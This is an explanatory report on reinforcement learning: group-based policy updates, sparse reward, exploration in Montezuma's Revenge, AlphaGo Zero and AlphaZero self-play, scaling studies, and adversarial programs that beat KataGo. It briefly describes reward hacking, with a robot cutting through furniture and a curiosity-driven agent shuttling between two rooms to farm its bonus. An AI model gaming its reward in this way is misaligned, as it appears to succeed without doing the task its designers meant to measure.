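# What limits reinforcement learning (data, reward or compute), and how far self-play can replace outside supervision

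## What reward, data and compute do in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score for the result, and a training rule makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Researchers have used it to train programs to play board games and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to make language models better at mathematics and programming. The main alternative is imitation, in which a system copies recorded examples. A reinforcement learner can surpass its examples, or learn without any, as long as there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

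Reinforcement learning needs computing power, experience of the task, and reliable reward scores. It is often unclear which of these limits a given system, and the remedies differ. More chips, for example, do little for a system whose scores are wrong. Self-play, in which a system produces its own opponents or problems, is the best-known attempt to replace people as the source of experience and tasks. How far it can do so depends a good deal on where the scores come from.

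### How a score changes a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In a video game, the situation is the picture on the screen and the actions are joystick moves. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, ending when the score arrives. The learner receives a reward signal, one or more numbers that measure how well the episode went.

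One of the simplest training rules is the policy-gradient update. After an episode of $T$ steps it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action that the policy $\pi_\theta$ chose, $R$ is the total reward for the episode, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the change. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make $a_t$ more probable in $s_t$. The baseline $b$ is an estimate of the expected reward. The update makes every action in the episode more probable if $R$ is above $b$, and less probable if $R$ is below it. The formula doesn't separate the actions that helped from those that didn't, so the rule relies on averaging over many episodes.

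Many systems train a second network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simpler arrangement for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem $G$ times, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline for each attempt. The quantity that takes the place of $R-b$ for attempt $i$, its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

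where $\bar r$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per problem than older methods, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how its peers did.

Suppose a model attempts one mathematics problem eight times, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update moves the model towards the two right attempts and away from the six wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the compute used for the attempts produces no change in the model.

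Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a version of this for right-or-wrong rewards. The update from one problem equals $\sigma$ times the difference between the average gradient of the right attempts and that of the wrong ones. With $k$ right answers out of 8, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{k(8-k)}/8$, which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single success and 0 when all the attempts are right or all are wrong.

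How often a group is useful therefore depends on the solve rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. At a solve rate of $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$:

| Solve rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 63% |

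At a solve rate of 0.001, then, more than 99 groups of 8 in every 100 change nothing.

Real problem sets contain plenty of such cases. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, succeeded in 64 attempts at each. They calculated that 44% of groups would be unanimous at a group size of 8, and 17% at a group size of 64. They also estimated that no group size would help with 11.2% of the problems, because the model solved them never (4.0%) or always (7.2%). That estimate is probably too high, because a problem with a true solve rate of 1% has a 53% chance of showing no success in 64 attempts, so the model would solve some of the "never" problems if given more attempts. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) analyses a training run in which the waste was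 much worse, with 85% of groups providing no gradient at the worst point.

### Sparse reward

A reward is sparse if most episodes never earn it, or if it arrives only at the end of a long episode. For example, suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two buttons. A learner that presses at random has one chance in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, of opening it in a given episode. It needs about a million episodes on average to get any reward, and until then every update is zero. If the same lock also shows a light after each correct press, the learner can keep the presses that lit it. Testing one new press per episode, it needs two tries per press on average, or about 40 episodes for the whole lock.

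In the "combination lock" problem in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), one wrong action ends the attempt, so the chance of reaching the reward by luck shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain of actions. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) tested a remedy on a similar problem, the "blind cliff walk", without moving the reward. Using one recorded success, they started the learner one step from the end, then two steps, and so on backwards. Learning time then grew with the square of the chain's length instead of exponentially. For a chain of 20 steps, that means on the order of 400 steps of practice instead of about a million.

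Sparse rewards are hard to fix by rewarding every step, because for most tasks nobody can say in advance what the correct steps are. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot on its way to a coffee machine. A reward for arriving is sparse, while a reward for getting closer is dense but may lead the robot into a dead end near the machine, or through the furniture. Going through the furniture would be reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

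### Montezuma's Revenge

For several years the standard test of sparse reward was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To reach the first reward, a key, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole, jump to a platform, climb down another ladder, avoid an enemy and climb again. In the best-known failure, cited in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), DQN, the DeepMind system that had learned many other Atari games, scored 0 after 200 million frames. Salimans and Chen estimated that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

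The first substantial progress came from curiosity bonuses, which are extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) estimated how often the agent had seen something like the current screen and gave a bonus inversely proportional to the square root of that count. The agent learned to move through 15 rooms, and one run consistently reached 6,600 points. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) instead based the bonus on the error of a network trained to reproduce the output of another network with fixed random weights. The error is larger on screens unlike those the first network has trained on, so it can measure novelty. The agent averaged 8,152 points with this bonus, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for PPO (a widely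 used policy-gradient method) without the bonus.

The PPO figure complicates the usual explanation. Burda and colleagues note that agents can reliably reach about 2,500 points with no special exploration, and that even a random agent finds the first key every few hundred thousand steps. Early systems therefore failed partly because they made poor use of the rare rewards they did find. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) reports that, on a stronger base agent, each bonus method tested scored higher than it had in its original paper, so comparisons between those papers partly reflect differences between the base agents.

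A curiosity bonus is also an intrinsic reward, one that the learner computes from its own outputs with no outside check. Its characteristic failure is to reward randomness that the learner can never learn to predict. Burda and colleagues trained an agent whose bonus was its error in predicting the next observation. The game settings sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could not predict whether one more step near a doorway would carry it into the next room. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, collecting the bonus, and scored 400. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent keeps watching static on a television.

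Go-Explore (Ecoffet and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) does not use the bonus. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar screens into one cell. It picks a cell, restores the game to that point, explores from there with random actions, and adds any new cells to the archive. It then trains a policy on the best trajectories so that the policy can cope with randomness in the game. Its mean score was 43,791, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method under the same conditions. When the researchers defined cells by room, position, level and keys in hand, the mean rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. The game's reward was as sparse as before, but Go-Explore added a memory and, in this version, the ability to restore a saved state, which is possible in a simulator but not in the physical world.

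### Three meanings of "data", and a test for what is scarce

A claim that reinforcement learning is short of data can mean that it lacks recorded human examples, such as expert games or worked solutions, fresh experience, meaning episodes the learner generates for itself, or tasks, meaning problems or levels on which it can practise. Salimans and Chen's Montezuma's Revenge agent used very different amounts of each. It learned one game from a single recording of about 15 minutes of play and about 50 billion frames of fresh experience, which took 128 graphics processors two weeks. It scored 74,500, slightly more than the recording, but its average score fell to 10,000 when the researchers made the game repeat actions at random.

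*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into external scarcity, a lack of human supervision, and internal scarcity, a lack of attempts by the model. The external category includes human ratings and preferences, which this report counts as reward, and the survey has no separate category for the supply of tasks. Tasks should have their own category because learning uses them up. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 very simple policies, the share of unanimous groups rose towards one during training because success had become certain on more and more problems. Such a learner runs out of useful tasks even with plenty of compute and a perfect grader.

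We can say a resource limits learning if adding more of it, with the others fixed, raises performance. Ecoffet and colleagues came close to running this test on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a given shelf. PPO trained for a billion frames without receiving any reward, so more experience alone did not help over that range. Go-Explore used the same sparse reward and found successful trajectories in about a fiftieth of the frames, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials. Experience did limit learning in Montezuma's Revenge with a curiosity bonus, where Burda and colleagues got higher scores when they ran more copies of the game in parallel.

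In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter language model on grade-school mathematics, using groups of 8 attempts. With a prompt that described the answer format but gave no examples, the model solved 0.08% of problems. At that rate, about 99.4% of groups would have been all wrong, and a run of 6,400 groups would have produced about 40 useful ones. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the solve rate to 18.3%, for which the formula predicts that 80% of groups will be useful. (The actual runs began with 72% and 44%, presumably because problems differ in difficulty and the formula assumes that they do not.) Hou also trained the model with only the question as the prompt, starting from a solve rate of 0.23%. After 80 steps, one of these runs had reached 8.9% and the other 1.3%, while the run with worked examples had reached 53%.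 The tasks, grader and number of training steps were the same. By the test, the limiting resource was a tiny quantity of example data, which helped by making reward less rare.

The test has three limitations. First, two resources can both limit learning at the same point. Second, the result holds only for the range tested. A thousand extra episodes don't help a learner facing the 20-step lock, but two million may be enough to open it. Third, few published experiments change only one thing at a time.

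### When compute can buy reward

Compute and reward are also partly interchangeable. A verifier is a procedure outside the learner that decides whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a program run. With a verifier, a developer can make up for rare reward by sampling more attempts. At a solve rate of 0.001, moving from 8 attempts per problem to 1,000 raises the chance of a useful group from 0.8% to 63%, for 125 times the computing. Much of the recent training of language models on checkable answers relies on this extra sampling. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, automates it by discarding groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail and drawing replacements. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO learned fastest of the three methods they compared, and it drew 3.5 times as many samples. However, the computing needed can rise steeply. Lengthening the lock from 20 steps to 40 raises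 the number of random episodes needed to about a trillion, and no realistic amount of computing would be enough for a lock much longer than that.

The gain from sampling more answers also depends on the quality of the verifier. Hou drew 32 answers to each of 512 problems and used verifiers of different quality to choose among them. A perfect verifier raised accuracy from 21% to 77%. One that checked only the format left it at 21%, even though the sample contained correct answers to many more of the problems.

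Training tolerated random errors in the verifier better than selection did. With a tenth of the verdicts flipped at random, two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the accuracy gain from the exact grader, since random errors largely average out over many groups. With the format check as the reward, 97% of answers had the right format, but the two runs achieved only 30% and 16% of the accuracy gain. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from one small model with two runs per setting. It is still plausible that a systematic error, such as rewarding format alone, does more harm than random errors, because more samples reinforce it.

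### Two kinds of self-play

In self-play, a learner trains against copies of itself or on tasks that it generates. In symmetric self-play, the copies have the same role, like the two players in a board game. The opponent is therefore always about as strong as the learner, and each game provides experience from both sides. The most famous modern example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. In asymmetric self-play, a proposer creates tasks and a solver attempts them.

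Symmetric self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 learned by playing against itself, and so did TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro described in 1995. TD-Gammon used temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts the estimated value of each position towards that of the next, so the result of a game can inform every move before it. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) group both programs with the later work on Go and observe that the players in all of them compete for an external reward. The rules of draughts and backgammon determine the winner without error and with very little computation, so a program that plays itself can keep producing experience and reward for as long as the computer runs.

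Sukhbaatar and colleagues wanted self-play where there is no opponent to beat. They gave one agent two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and stops, and Bob must then either undo what she did or, after a reset, repeat it. If Alice took time $t_A$ and Bob takes time $t_B$, their rewards are

$$R_B=-\gamma\,t_B,\qquad R_A=\gamma\,\max(0,\;t_B-t_A)$$

with $\gamma$ a scaling constant. Bob gains by being quick. Alice gains when Bob is slower than she was, but her own time counts against her, so her best choice is the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. As Bob improves, the tasks get harder without anyone having to design them. For a finite, deterministic world the researchers argue that, once neither can improve against the other, Bob knows the quickest route between any two states. If a slower route remained, Alice could profit by setting it as a task.

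In a corridor of 25 positions, this scheme did as well in the end as a count-based curiosity bonus. When Alice moved at random, she helped Bob at first but later held him back, because she never set him a long journey. In a small maze with a key, a door and a light switch, agents that had practised by self-play learned to reach a flag much sooner than agents trained on the flag alone. However, this comparison counts only the episodes with the flag, not the self-play episodes. The experiment shows that self-play reduced the agents' need for outside reward, but the self-play took extra compute.

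The scheme also depends on its environment more than the word "self-play" suggests. Alice demonstrates every task by doing it, which guarantees that a solution exists, at least where the environment can be reset or her actions can be reversed. The simulator can then verify Bob's success automatically and exactly by comparing his final state with the target. A proposer that writes mathematics problems or programming exercises has neither advantage by default, because it can pose a question that has no answer or one whose answer nobody can check.

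## Go and chess: how AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero made their own training data

Reinforcement learning has needed the least outside help in Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's first strong Go program, AlphaGo, began by imitating expert players, and it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random play with little more than the rules (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). Silver, Hubert and colleagues then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a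 General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

### One turn of the loop

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, with parameters $\theta$. Given a board position $s$ and the moves that led to it, the network produces two outputs:

$$(\mathbf p, v)=f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf p$ lists a probability for each possible move, and $v$ predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

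The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead through possible continuations. For each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not examined before. The network evaluates that position once, and the program adds the value to the running average of every move on the line. At each step, the simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

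$$Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets the amount of exploration. The right-hand term is large for moves that the network favours and few simulations have tried. It shrinks as $N$ grows, so the search starts from the network's preferences and relies increasingly on the lookahead's results.

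After the last simulation, the program converts the counts $N$ into search probabilities $\boldsymbol\pi$, which are proportional to $N$ early in a game. Suppose the network gives three moves, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The early simulations mostly try A, but they reveal a strong reply, so A's average value falls and later simulations mostly try B. If A ends with 200 simulations, B with 1,300 and C with 100, the search probabilities are 0.125, 0.8125 and 0.0625.

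The search can correct the network because it looks at positions several moves later, where the effect of a mistake is easier to see. Silver and colleagues point out that, in AlphaZero, averaging the network's estimates also cancels some of its errors. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the exact score from the rules instead of the network's estimate.

The program picks a move according to $\boldsymbol\pi$, searches again for the other side with the same network, and continues until both sides pass, one side resigns or the game reaches 722 moves. The rules then determine the winner. For every position in the game, the program stores $s$, $\boldsymbol\pi$ and $z$, where $z$ is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

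$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player then lost, the squared error is $(-1-0.2)^2=1.44$.

The cross-entropy term $-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p$ measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. In the example it is 1.19, and it would fall to 0.60 if the network matched the search exactly. Its gradient with respect to the network's raw score for a move is $p-\pi$, so training lowers A's score in proportion to 0.475 and raises B's in proportion to 0.5125.

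The term $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, with $c=0.0001$, penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

The improved network then guides the search in the next games. As a safeguard, AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate training data only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest parameters.

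### Why the loop works

In Go, the reward comes only at the end of a game that may last hundreds of moves. It is about as delayed as the rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, but every finished game provides one, because even when both players move at random, one of them wins. The reward also takes almost no compute to calculate. Human scoring is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory, so AlphaGo Zero's designers trained it under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a program can apply to any final position.

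Playing a copy of itself also keeps the learner's win rate near one half. At that rate, right-or-wrong rewards produce the strongest updates, and each result carries the most information. A later section measures this information for language models.

The simple policy-gradient update makes every move of a winning game more probable, including the bad ones. AlphaGo Zero's search addresses this weakness by giving the move probabilities their own target at every position. That target doesn't depend on who won, so the network can learn good moves from the losing side too. The game result trains only the value $v$. The three-day training run used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions from 4.9 million games, or about 290 training examples for each game result. Each example has target probabilities for up to 362 moves.

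The learner produces these detailed targets itself, since the search relies on the network's values. The targets stay tied to the real game through the recorded winners, which train $v$, and through the exact scores of any finished games the search reaches.

### Strength, and the comparison with human games

The table lists the main runs. A simulation count is per move during self-play, and the AlphaZero figures are those of the 2017 preprint.

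| Run | Games of self-play | Simulations | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 1,600 | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 800 | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 800 | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
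| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 800 | 34 hours | 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master won all 60 online games it played against top professionals in January 2017. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs with evaluation rules that people had designed and tuned. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine.

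On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days scored 5,185, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. AlphaGo Zero's network scored 3,055 without search, so looking ahead during play added more than 2,000 points.

Silver and colleagues tested the value of human games by training a second network of the same design to imitate experts on the KGS Go server. It predicted 60.4% of expert moves in a held-out set, better than earlier systems. This network was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting human moves and the results of professional games, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also found many standard corner sequences on its own and later came to prefer variations that professionals had not known.

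This comparison shows that self-play did better than imitation, but not whether starting self-play from human games would have helped. AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing that, because it started from human games and then used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, which beat it easily. Master also used hand-designed inputs and an older method of evaluating positions, so the match cannot isolate the effect of the human games. The results do show that a Go program can become superhuman without human games.

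AlphaGo Zero's designers still gave it the rules of Go to use in its search, a network suited to a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change what a position means. AlphaZero did without the rotations and reflections. *MuZero*, the system in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), also did without the rules inside its search. It searched with a learned model that predicts the consequences of moves, and it was still superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, as well as the best system of its time on Atari games. During training, MuZero still needed the real game to supply experience and determine who had won.

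### Most of the computing went into making data

The training times look short because AlphaZero used so much hardware. It used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's processors for neural networks, to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. About 78 processors generated games for each one used in training, although the two generations differ in speed. The 34-hour training run for Go used 170,000 processor-hours to generate games and about 2,200 to train the network.

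The imbalance comes from the search. The network may have to evaluate 800 positions to produce one training position. Learning from that position takes a few times as much work as a single evaluation, because the network processes it once forwards and then computes the gradient. AlphaZero's scarce resource was high-quality experience, and the amount DeepMind could generate depended on how many processors it could run.

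With self-play, more compute can supply more training games, deeper search or a larger network, so data and compute were not separate limits here. AlphaGo Zero's training progressed smoothly, without the collapse that earlier work on self-play had led researchers to expect. A larger network and a longer run then produced a stronger player.

### What scaling studies found

If compute is the limit, playing strength should rise predictably with compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tested this with Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex suits the test because its difficulty changes with board size, and because another program, MoHex, plays it perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, then played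 2,800 saved versions against one another.

Between random play and perfect play, the best Elo rating for a given amount of training compute was close to a straight line:

$$\text{Elo}\approx 510\log_{10}C-430\,n-4400$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $n$ is the width of the board, and perfect play has a rating of 0. Ten times as much compute adds about 500 points. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two games in three. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by $10^{430/510}$, or about 7.

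Reaching near-perfect play on the 9 by 9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. If the same trend continued, a 13 by 13 board would take $7^4$ (about 2,400) times as long, or about 300 days on that card.

Jones also found that training compute could replace compute used during play. With ten times as much training compute, a program needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play at the same strength.

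*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers grew as a power of network size and of training compute, at least over part of the range. Strength here is a number $\gamma$, defined so that a player with strength $\gamma_1$ beats one with strength $\gamma_2$ with probability $\gamma_1/(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)$. Elo is proportional to the logarithm of $\gamma$, so a power law in compute gives a straight line when Elo is plotted against the logarithm of compute, the same kind of line that Jones found.

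By the test of adding one resource at a time, compute limited these systems until they reached perfect play or used up their budgets. Network design also mattered. When Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games, using a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the move and value predictions in one network added about another 600.

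Both scaling studies measure strength by results between programs trained in the same way, so their ratings would not reveal a weakness that all the programs shared. Jones notes that Elo also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C.

### Programs that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such a weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by AlphaZero-style self-play with several improvements, including a network that also predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game. This gives it many more training targets per game than the winner alone. Its developers had trained it for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

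The researchers trained an adversary, a program meant only to beat KataGo. Its training loop was much the same as AlphaGo Zero's, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Unlike a program in self-play, the adversary did not start with an equal opponent. A random network almost always loses to KataGo, so the researchers began with earlier, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

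Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary had more points under the Tromp-Taylor rules. The attack depended on a quirk of the scoring, and a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass stopped it completely.

When the researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, they found a more serious attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

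This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. More search helped KataGo only partly. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million simulations for each move, which would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

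The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Winning is therefore not transitive among these players. Earlier theoretical work had argued that games such as Go become more transitive as players become stronger, which would have made this pattern unlikely at KataGo's level.

People can also use the attack. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have repeated the attack on several other strong programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

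### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used just 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

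In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries beat each defended program.

| Defence | Defender's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Self-play from attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
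| Self-play from attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The other results in the table all came from variants of the cyclic attack.

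For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. The final program beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the program's compute won 81% of games when the program used 512 simulations. The defence made attacks harder, since that adversary won 4% of games at 4,096 simulations. But the adversary from the last round, trained with 26% of the program's compute, still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations.

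The third defence tested an explanation proposed by KataGo's developer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. Such a network might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top professionals but lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it. The original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 simulations.

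### Positions the loop never visits

These failures occurred in a game with an exact reward, abundant compute and tens of millions of practice games. The most likely explanation is that self-play generates a narrow range of experience. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. AlphaGo Zero's longest run produced 29 million games of no more than 722 moves each, which contain at most 21 billion positions. A network has to generalise from those to all the others, and self-play tests it only on positions that arise in its own games.

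Ordinary mistakes don't last long in self-play, because a copy of the learner can find them and win, but a mistake that both copies share can persist. Suppose the network wrongly treats a large ring as safe. To exploit the error, the opponent would have to spend many moves surrounding the ring. The same network probably gives those moves low probabilities and low values, so the search formula assigns them few simulations. The capture therefore rarely happens, and $z$ hardly ever contradicts the mistaken value of $v$. AlphaGo Zero added random noise to its move choices so that it would try unusual moves, but the search could still reject moves that looked bad, and a cyclic attack needs a long series of them.

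The success of the first defence against the original adversary supports this account. Seeding fewer than one game in a thousand with the missing positions stopped an attack that 10 million simulations per move had failed to stop. Later attacks show that missing positions are only part of the problem. KataGo had by then trained on many rings, but slightly different ones still defeated it. A human who understands the attack can handle all of them about equally easily. The network seems to have learned particular shapes without learning the general rule that connects them.

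Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, since playing a single opponent of equal strength that evaluates positions the same way may discourage exploration. They haven't isolated its effect, however, because the vision transformer experiment replaced the network but kept the training method, and none of these studies tested the same network with a different way of choosing opponents. The weakness could also come from deep learning in general. Idealised forms of self-play provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but that guarantee doesn't extend to a finite run against recent versions of one network.

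The obvious remedy is to train against more varied opponents, but finding them takes a lot of compute. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Both groups of researchers suggest training against a population of different players instead of a single copy, as DeepMind had already done for StarCraft II.

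## Self-play in StarCraft II, Diplomacy and simulated driving

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. Self-play has its strongest theoretical backing in such games. StarCraft II is also zero-sum when two people play it, but a learner can explore very little of it through random play. Diplomacy has seven players who can help one another. Drivers' interests mostly coincide in traffic, since nobody gains from a crash.

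### What a zero-sum game guarantees

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. Let $u(\pi,\mu)$ be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy $\pi$ against strategy $\mu$. If the game treats both players alike, an equilibrium strategy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$u(\pi^*,\mu)\ge 0\quad\text{for every opponent strategy }\mu$$

Noam Brown, a researcher known for his poker and Diplomacy programs, uses rock-paper-scissors as an example of an equilibrium strategy in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Noam Brown*. The strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time. The player then wins, draws and loses equally often against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. This prevents opponents from exploiting the player, but the player also only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

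A program that reached equilibrium by playing only itself would therefore be safe against unfamiliar opponents, but self-play does not always reach equilibrium. Naive self-play, in which the learner always plays its latest copy, fails completely in some very simple zero-sum games, according to slides from a 2019 talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

Self-play can go in circles in rock-paper-scissors. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, and the learner starts by playing rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, then paper averages 0.25 a game against it, rock averages 0 and scissors averages -0.25. A learner that always plays the best response to its latest copy switches to paper, then to scissors, then to rock, then back to paper. After the first switch, each version beats the previous one every time, but the learner never gets harder for a new opponent to beat.

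Fictitious self-play avoids this by training against an equal mixture of all earlier versions. If one earlier version plays rock and another plays paper, paper earns 0.5 on average against the mixture and scissors earns 0, so the learner plays paper again. It still changes its move from time to time, but the mixture of all its versions approaches one third each of rock, paper and scissors.

### Why AlphaStar started from human games

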